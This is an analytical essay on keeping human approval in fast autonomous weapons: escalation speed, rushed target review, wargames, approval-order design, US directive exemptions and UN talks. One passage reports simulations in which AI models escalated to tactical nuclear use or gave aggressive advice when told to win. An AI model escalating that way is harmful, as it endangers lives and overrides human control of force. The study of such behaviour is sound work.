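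Distance limits how far this can go before leaders hear about it. If two fleets 100 km apart fire subsonic missiles at each other, each missile takes five and a half minutes to arrive, so after ten minutes only the first has landed. Armed drones and gun turrets facing each other across a border might respond in ten seconds, which allows 60 rounds in the same ten minutes. At r = 1.1 the last of those rounds would average about 300 shots. (These numbers are invented, and the drones would probably run out of ammunition first.)

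Stopping the fighting may also be difficult. The American think tank CNAS (2021) warns that people could lose control of escalation if combat outpaces them. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, a 2020 RAND commentary by Burgess Laird, gives an example in which one side cuts back its attacks to show that it wants to talk, but the other side's weapons, programmed to exploit every opening, attack harder.

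### Targets that arrive faster than approvals

Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and a proper review takes ten minutes. Four reviewers can handle 24 an hour, so after ten hours 360 targets are waiting. Headquarters could add six reviewers or ask the software for fewer targets. It could also let reviewers spend only four minutes on each target, which would stop the queue from growing, but any harm from the shorter reviews would go unnoticed that day.

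Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, make the strongest case that the review will break down as other stages speed up. They compare the problem to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they eat or hide the chocolates they miss. The supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

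On this view, officers in a machine-speed system would also improvise. They might approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each bundle contains, or accept the software's advice without the required checks. They might also change the settings without permission, for example by hiding detail from the display or letting the software handle more cases alone. The queue would move again and the force could still say that a human was in the loop, but the machine would be making most of the decisions. Because the stages depend on each other, a shortcut at one desk could cause failures at others. Hill and Gerras conclude that lethal systems without human intervention are probably inevitable. They also suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person advised by an AI.

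Their evidence is weaker than their argument. It includes quotations from the Lavender interviews and a study by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants to be less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. The shortcuts are plausible, but the argument assumes that nobody can slow the rate at which targets arrive. That is true of incoming missiles but not of a list of buildings, because headquarters decides how many buildings its software proposes.

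People also rubber-stamp decisions when they have plenty of time. The Cipher Brief cites a ProPublica report that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and hired less skilled Americans to enter the changes for them. These "digital escorts" often didn't understand what they were entering, and a slower pace would not have given them the skills to. Bundling many decisions into one approval can still involve real judgment, as when an officer knowingly approves fire at a whole drone raid.

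### Conventional strikes on warning and command systems

Laird imagines a war around 2030 in which Russia has invaded the Baltic states. NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. NATO sees the attack as an ordinary step towards driving out the invaders. But Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks as these targets, so Moscow may fear that NATO is trying to disarm it and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still can.

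Such strikes remove the means of checking a warning. With its radars gone, a government that fires on warning still has the same few minutes, but only one source. In the earlier peacetime example, an alarm from one source was real about once in 1,000 times, while an alarm confirmed by a second source was as likely to be real as not. Fear of having too little time also leads to calls for more automation. The Nation quotes a proposal for an American system with "predetermined response decisions", which its supporters justify by "attack-time compression".

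Ukraine has partly tested this link. Its drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir in May 2024 and destroyed bombers built to carry nuclear weapons in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to think that a nuclear attack would follow. The same strikes by the United States would be far more alarming. Much also depends on whether a state still has forces that can retaliate after an attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on stability depends fundamentally on these second-strike capabilities.

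### Fencing off the fast stage

A force can let machines act fast within narrow limits without speeding up anything else if the action ends by itself and doesn't force anyone to respond quickly. Interception often meets both conditions and can even give leaders more time. When Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, defenders stopped nearly all of them, and Israel waited five days before responding with a limited strike. Iran's attack on Al Udeid in June 2025 killed nobody, and President Trump announced a ceasefire within hours. Israel and the United States had other reasons for restraint, including Iran's advance notice, but hundreds of deaths would have made waiting much harder. Horowitz and colleagues expect that automation, used properly, could give leaders more time in a crisis.

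In a blockade, it is much harder to keep machine-speed firing separate from decisions that need human authorization. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes a thought experiment by Horowitz, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 have weapons that automatically fire at any Soviet ship crossing the line. The Soviets might turn back if they believed the weapons would fire, but if they thought the threat was a bluff, the weapons would start a fight that neither government had chosen. The real blockade left room for discretion, and the US Navy let a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, through after it identified itself.

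The two views make different predictions.

| What to measure | If the pressure spreads | If the fence holds |
|---|---|---|
| Review time for a fixed target once software proposes more of them | Falls | Stays the same, while the queue or the staff grows |
| Share of proposals that reviewers reject | Falls as volume rises | Stays about the same, unless the software improves |
| Time leaders take to respond after automatic defences have fired | Gets shorter | Stays the same or gets longer |

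The Gaza interviews fit the middle column, and the case of the Ukrainian soldiers who received satellite images quickly and then watched a building for three days fits the right-hand column. Both are anecdotes, and no armed force has published the review times needed to settle the question.

### RAND's wargame

The best-known test of whether machine speed causes escalation is a wargame in RAND's 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In its future scenario, China dominates East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous weapons. Players could change how autonomous their systems were, and some did so to show resolve.

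The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, gives the sequence of moves:

1. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI adviser, with little effect.
2. American and Japanese ships held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences fully automatic. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
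4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
5. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew.

Yuna Wong, who worked on the game, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that it was "a different game" after the first deaths.

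RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The moves in the game support two other explanations at least as well: the AI's blockade confused the Americans, and attacking uncrewed machines seemed low-stakes. Sinking the submarine turned the game deadly, and nothing in the Sasakawa account suggests that the players had only minutes to decide on it. The automatic missile defences in the second move, which were probably the fastest systems in the game, did not provoke escalation.

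RAND also judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. The United States and Japan came closest to this arrangement, but it left the initiative to China. Losing the initiative is a disadvantage of deciding slowly, though it differs from missing a deadline. One game can't show how often any of this would happen, and War on the Rocks notes that a game played once or twice is valuable partly for showing how players reach their decisions.

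### Later experiments

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test from 2023. CSIS randomly divided 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, into two groups. Both groups faced a nuclear-armed rival scripted to escalate in every round, but only one group knew how advanced the rival's AI was. The groups' first responses to the crisis did not differ significantly, and most players in both combined diplomacy or other pressure with military options.

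This is weak evidence against the idea that AI on the other side is enough by itself to make people rash. With about 15 people in each group, the test could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as half of one group escalating and nearly all of the other. It also varied what players knew about the rival's AI but did not vary how fast they had to respond. CSIS does warn that attacks on a rival's networks could blind the rival and set off a dead hand, which is the danger Laird describes.

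In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), AI models playing against each other used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a simulated crisis in which the models kept finding ways to de-escalate, even when one side had more tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks came only after that side was instructed to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't say whether the goal, the models or the freedom to choose moves made the difference. But a commander who tells a planning system to win quickly may get aggressive advice for reasons unrelated to any deadline.

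In a game on prevention run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refuses to, or agrees and then breaks them, Breaking Defense reported in 2024. In the earlier formula, one side can lower r by itself, though perhaps not far enough.

### The flash crash of 2010

The stock market has already had an accident at machine speed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by American regulators, its program sold at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and traded them among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half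 minutes. The exchange's computers then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Regulators responded with more trading halts. From June 2010, a large company's shares stopped trading for five minutes if they moved 10% within five minutes, and limits on how far prices can move later replaced that rule. In March 2020 a separate rule stopped the whole market for 15 minutes on four days. Halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300, and traders struggled to value funds when some of the shares inside them weren't trading.

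On a battlefield, as in this market, programs that each follow a sensible rule can drive one another into a result that nobody wanted. Physical combat is usually much slower than trading, because missiles take minutes to arrive and launchers run empty, but cyberattacks are closer to the market's pace. The other differences make war more dangerous. Nobody can undo a sinking, and no authority can halt both navies the way an exchange can halt trading. A navy that stops all its weapons during an attack may lose ships, though it could stop its automatic fire at launchers and keep its interceptors running.

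### Signs that a deadline is self-made

When a fast stage puts pressure on a slow one, the people at the slow stage feel a deadline even if the enemy hasn't set one. The table lists signs that it is time to apply the earlier test for an external clock.

| Sign | What to ask | When the hurry may still be real |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders present approvals per hour as a success | How many proposals did reviewers reject, and how many strikes were mistakes? | The opening attack has to hit many targets before they scatter |
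| Staff skip the re-check of a building | What would happen if the strike waited a day? | A radar there endangers aircraft already on their way |
| The deadline moves or vanishes when someone questions it | Who set it, and why? | The enemy's plans changed |
| Officers rush the approval, then the strike waits for hours | Why couldn't the review use those hours? | Crews needed the order before they could prepare |
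| Easy and hard cases get the same few seconds | Can a reviewer set a doubtful case aside? | All the cases belong to one incoming raid |

Speed has become a measure of success in its own right. The Lowy Institute reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth has urged the Pentagon to "accelerate like hell". The 2024 Georgetown study of Maven described an army corps that aimed for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people share that work, each person has 72 seconds per decision. The corps at least counted the targets it dismissed as well as those it chose.

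Tracking how many targets reviewers reject can reveal a hurried review before anyone hits the wrong building. Suppose software proposes 400 targets a day, 20 of them are wrong, and reviewers catch half, so they reject ten. If the software starts proposing 1,600 a day with the same error rate, 80 will be wrong, and reviewers should reject 40. If they still reject ten, they are catching one mistake in eight, and 70 wrong targets get through each day instead of ten.

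## Writing human approval into fast systems

Once a force has measured a decision window, it needs to give the crew an order specifying who approves a shot, by when, and what happens if nobody answers. The force should write the order for a short window and a slow reviewer, not average ones.

Suppose 19 out of 20 officers can judge a contact within 30 seconds in drills. Against the subsonic missile in the earlier ship example, the crew has 51 seconds if it wants to keep a second shot, so an officer can approve the launch. Against the fast missile, the crew has 11 seconds even if it settles for a single shot, which is too short for most officers. If three subsonic missiles arrive together and one officer judges them in turn, each gets 17 seconds, which is also too short. The order may therefore have to change with the number of missiles, even when they are all the same type.

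### Four forms of approval

| Form | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Per-engagement approval | Nearly all reviews finish within the window, and the link to the approver is reliable | Requests pile up, or the reviewer approves them without checking |
| Approval with a time limit | There is usually time to answer, but waiting indefinitely would do harm | Nobody answers, and the default turns out to be wrong |
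| Supervised autonomy | There is too little time to judge each shot, but enough to stop a series of bad ones | The supervisor notices the error too late |
| Pre-authorization | There is no time or no link, and sensors can check the facts that matter | The situation changes after the person has approved |

A force should start at the top of the table and move down only when the measured window rules a form out.

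The effect of a time limit depends on what the system does when nobody answers. If an unanswered request lapses after 30 seconds, a person still has to approve every shot. If the system fires after 30 seconds without an answer, the person only has a veto, which is supervised autonomy with a delay. Letting the request lapse suits a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow, while firing by default may suit defense against a missile that is about to hit a ship.

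Supervised autonomy limits a run of mistakes but often can't prevent the first one. Suppose a gun engages a new target every five seconds and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to notice an error and stop the gun. It may have fired at three more targets by then. That could be acceptable if the targets are small drones over a trench, but not if one of them might be an airliner.

### What a pre-authorization has to specify

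The target description should use properties that a sensor can measure, such as speed, height and heading. "Hostile aircraft" is a conclusion, so an order that uses it leaves the system to decide what counts as hostile. Just Security mentions the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s. A radar signal is easy to detect, but whoever launches the drone still has to know that no friendly or civilian radar is transmitting nearby.

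Limits on area and duration help protect non-targets that the target description can't exclude. They work best when the commander knows who else is in the area. The authorization should expire before that knowledge is out of date, for example before the next scheduled flight.

A limit on the number of engagements can reveal a malfunction. If officers expect ten drones and the system has already fired at 30 objects, either the raid is larger than expected or the system is firing at other things, such as birds. The limit should count objects rather than shots, and the system should alert an officer well before reaching it, because a defence that switched off during a raid could be worse than one without a limit.

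The stopping conditions should include a loss of information, such as from a radar fault, as well as an order from the crew. To keep renewal from becoming a formality, whoever renews the authorization should first have to confirm something that may have changed, such as the list of friendly aircraft in the air.

The log should contain the order in force, what the sensors showed about each object, which rule the object matched, and what the crew saw and did. It should also include the objects the system left alone. A complete log could have settled a dispute over Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya. In 2021 a United Nations report described the drones attacking retreating forces without a data link to an operator. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

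### Drafts for a ship and a base

The first draft is for a warship sailing alone in a strait. The second is for a base that expects a raid by propeller drones from the north. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Ship | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Objects below 50 m flying towards the ship at more than 200 m/s | Objects below 1,500 m flying towards the base at 100–300 km/h that don't answer the identification query |
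| Approval | Above 350 m/s, fire at once. Otherwise ask the duty officer, and fire if there is no answer in 30 seconds | The base commander approves fire at the whole raid, and an operator watches |
| Area | Within 28 km of the ship | 1–6 km north of the fence, with no fire towards the village |
| Duration | 6 hours | 20 minutes |
| Number | 12 objects, with an alert at 8 | 60 objects, with an alert at 40 |
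| Stop if | A friendly jet comes within 60 km, the radar develops a fault, or an officer orders it | A friendly or civilian aircraft approaches or asks to take off, the link to air traffic control fails, or the operator orders it |
| After stopping | An officer approves each shot | An operator approves each shot |
| Renewal | The captain, after checking friendly flight plans | The base commander, after air traffic control confirms that the sector is clear |
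| Log | Order, sensor data, rule matched, crew actions, objects left alone | The same, plus each confirmation from air traffic control |

The ship's 30-second limit comes from the earlier window calculation. Against a missile flying at 350 m/s, the crew would have about 39 seconds and could still fire twice. The 200 m/s speed limit protects the ship's own helicopter, which can't fly that fast, but not a friendly jet at low altitude, so automatic fire has to stop when one approaches.

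The base's target description also fits many helicopters and light aircraft. A working transponder would protect some of them, but the main protection is the confirmation that nothing else is flying in the sector. That is why the authorization lasts only 20 minutes and ends when an aircraft asks to take off. A base beside a busy airport couldn't safely use this draft and would need more operators and individual approvals.

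### How many approvals fit

A commander may want several people to agree before a strike. Suppose five people receive a request at the same time, and each has a 90% chance of answering within two minutes, independently of the others. The chance that at least three answer is

10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ = 0.991

The chance that all five answer is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so requiring everyone's approval would block about 41% of sound requests just because somebody was slow or away.

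The number of approvals also affects how many wrongful strikes get through. The table assumes that everyone who answers approves a sound request and has a 20% chance of approving a wrongful one by mistake.

| Approvals required | Sound requests approved in time | Wrongful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One designated person | 90% | 18% |
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 63% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 4.4% |
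| Four of five | 91.9% | 0.4% |
| All five | 59% | 0.02% |

Requiring approval from three of five people works better than relying on a single approver on both counts. Letting any one of the five approve is the most dangerous rule, because one careless approver is enough to let a wrongful request through.

The two minutes fit within the 5 minutes 20 seconds available against the long-range ballistic missile in the earlier table, but not within the 69 seconds available against a subsonic missile. If a request goes to three officers in turn instead of all at once, and each can take two minutes, it may need six minutes. The chance that all three answer in time is only 73%.

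The weakest assumption here is that each person's availability is independent of the others'. If jamming cuts off all five people 5% of the time, the three-of-five rule works 94% of the time instead of 99%, and adding approvers on the same link could not raise that above 95%. A second link that also fails 5% of the time, but independently, would restore it to almost 99%.

Approvers can also all make the same mistake. If one wrongful request in ten contains an error that misleads everyone who reads it, such as an outdated map label, about 14% of wrongful requests get through instead of 4.4%. Giving one approver a different source of information would probably help more than adding a sixth approver who sees the same screen.

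The order must also specify what happens when nobody answers a request for approval, and an enemy may try to exploit that rule by jamming the link. Jamming removes the human check if silence counts as consent, and can switch off the defence if silence counts as refusal. Refusal is nearly always the better default for an attack. For a defence, authority could pass to an officer on the spot, who doesn't need the link.

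In a letter to the defense secretary, US Senator Gallego (2026) raises a related danger. An adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians, so that the host country restricts American use of its bases. An order that relies on one easily faked signal would make such manipulation easier.

### Five seconds to review a strike

ARI proposes a default delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The delay would apply to attacks on people and on platforms such as ships, but not to systems that intercept incoming munitions. Commanders could waive it for operational reasons.

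The figure is a compromise between several kinds of evidence. ARI reads the driving research as showing that people understand almost nothing in under three seconds and that their understanding improves until about seven. It takes its upper limit from studies in which troops got worse at identifying targets when position updates arrived ten seconds late. But those studies don't show that a ten-second review is too long, because they measured the effect of old data, and an officer's display can keep updating during a review.

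ARI's main historical case is doubtful too. ARI says the Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds to decide, but according to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew's main problem was poor information, and a five-second minimum would have changed nothing.

Five seconds is enough to recognize something obvious or to notice that the machine has marked a hospital, but it is too short for most of the judgements that matter. People in the earlier driving experiments needed 7 to 12 seconds to take in a simple layout. In ARI's own opening example, a naval officer sees a recommendation, with 94% confidence, to attack a small boat. She has no time to ask whether the intercepted radio signal came from that boat or whether the software's training data included that type of hull, and she couldn't answer either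 question in five seconds.

The five-second delay would still help by ruling out instant approval, and it would add only 2% to a four-minute drone strike. But the minimum could become the standard. The 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described in Gaza were four times as long as it requires. ARI says commanders can demand longer reviews where civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous. But the default applies to decisions that are not urgent, and reviewers seldom have a reason to stop at five seconds in those cases.

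A force could instead find the right minimum review time by planting known mistakes among the targets in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch under different time limits. If they caught 20% in five seconds, 60% in 20 seconds and 65% in a minute, 20 seconds would be a sensible minimum for that kind of target.

### The American exception for defensive weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets the official categories of autonomy, normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

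- An operator supervises it.
- It selects only "materiel targets", meaning equipment.
- It is for "local defense", to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks".
- It protects a base with people on it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

The Department doesn't explain these limits, but two reasons seem likely. Sensors can measure whether an object is flying fast towards a ship, but whether a person is a lawful target can depend on whether they are a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender, which is much harder to turn into a rule. Mistakes are also less likely to kill when a weapon targets only equipment, because most of what it fires at has nobody in it. They still can, as happened when Patriot missiles shot down aircraft in 2003.

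Firing without human approval is a smaller problem in local defence. The attacker's approach determines how quickly the defender must respond, and the defender often knows who else is supposed to be nearby. The weapon's task also ends when the attack does. A weapon that searches a valley for tanks has none of these advantages, and its owner could usually have waited for a person to approve the strike.

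The exemption removes only the extra senior review. The weapon still needs testing and a legal review, and it must still allow appropriate human judgement. Officials have to document that the weapon qualifies, and commanders may not modify it or use it in other ways without senior approval. For example, a base would need that approval to put its automatic turret on a truck and send it out to hunt vehicles.

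The review also takes place long before any attack, so skipping it gets a weapon into service sooner but saves no time in combat. Guidance that Defense Secretary Hegseth issued in November can likewise save time only before combat. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) says the guidance is meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

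A crewed boat is also equipment, so the exception is wider than ARI's exemption for incoming munitions. The exception sets no distance for "local" or time limit for "time-critical", and it doesn't require the weapon to be at the base it defends. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed ships, and it doesn't mention local defence or urgent attacks. As written, it could cover a weapon that protects an uncrewed boat from a slow threat, even with plenty of time for a human to authorize the response.

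Supervision is also least effective in a saturation attack, when there are too many targets to follow. To measure what supervision achieves, the Department could require developers to show in tests how many engagements a system completes before a supervisor can stop it.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also ordered a yearly review.

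There was no public report by early December that the Pentagon had issued the update. It may have missed the deadline or finished a version without publishing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo setting out the next steps for the military's new drone command, and none of the steps it reports concerns the directive. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say what a new one changes.

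Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, thought 90 days was enough for a modest update but not for a proper overhaul, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. Gallego worried that the update would reduce testing and human judgement to get weapons into service faster. He has some grounds for this, since Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January Hegseth told the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which implied that it would reassess earlier restraints.

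Official statements are a poor guide to what the policy says. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's 2023 text does not require this, and its exception lets supervised weapons choose their own targets.

Congress might settle part of this by law. NOTUS reports that the Senate's defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define those levels. The bill would also make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

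Any such rule needs people to check that the armed forces follow it. Oliverio reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Officials told congressional auditors that AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

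### International talks

As of December 2026, no treaty specifically governed autonomous weapons. On 21 November, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules, but that the effort failed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding agreement by 2026.

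About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The agreement to hold talks leaves open whether any new rules will be binding. The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block the result. Some observers have therefore suggested negotiating elsewhere, which would allow a treaty sooner, but probably without the countries that build most of these weapons.

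The United States and China may have agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to this after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

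Even if both governments confirmed Bessent's version, "involved" could mean anything from approving each shot to switching on a ship's defences at the start of a watch. Both navies have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, so the governments probably did not mean that a person must approve every shot. A written agreement would be much clearer if it listed the decisions that always need individual approval, such as launching a nuclear weapon or bombing a building, and allowed pre-authorization only for intercepting weapons already in flight.
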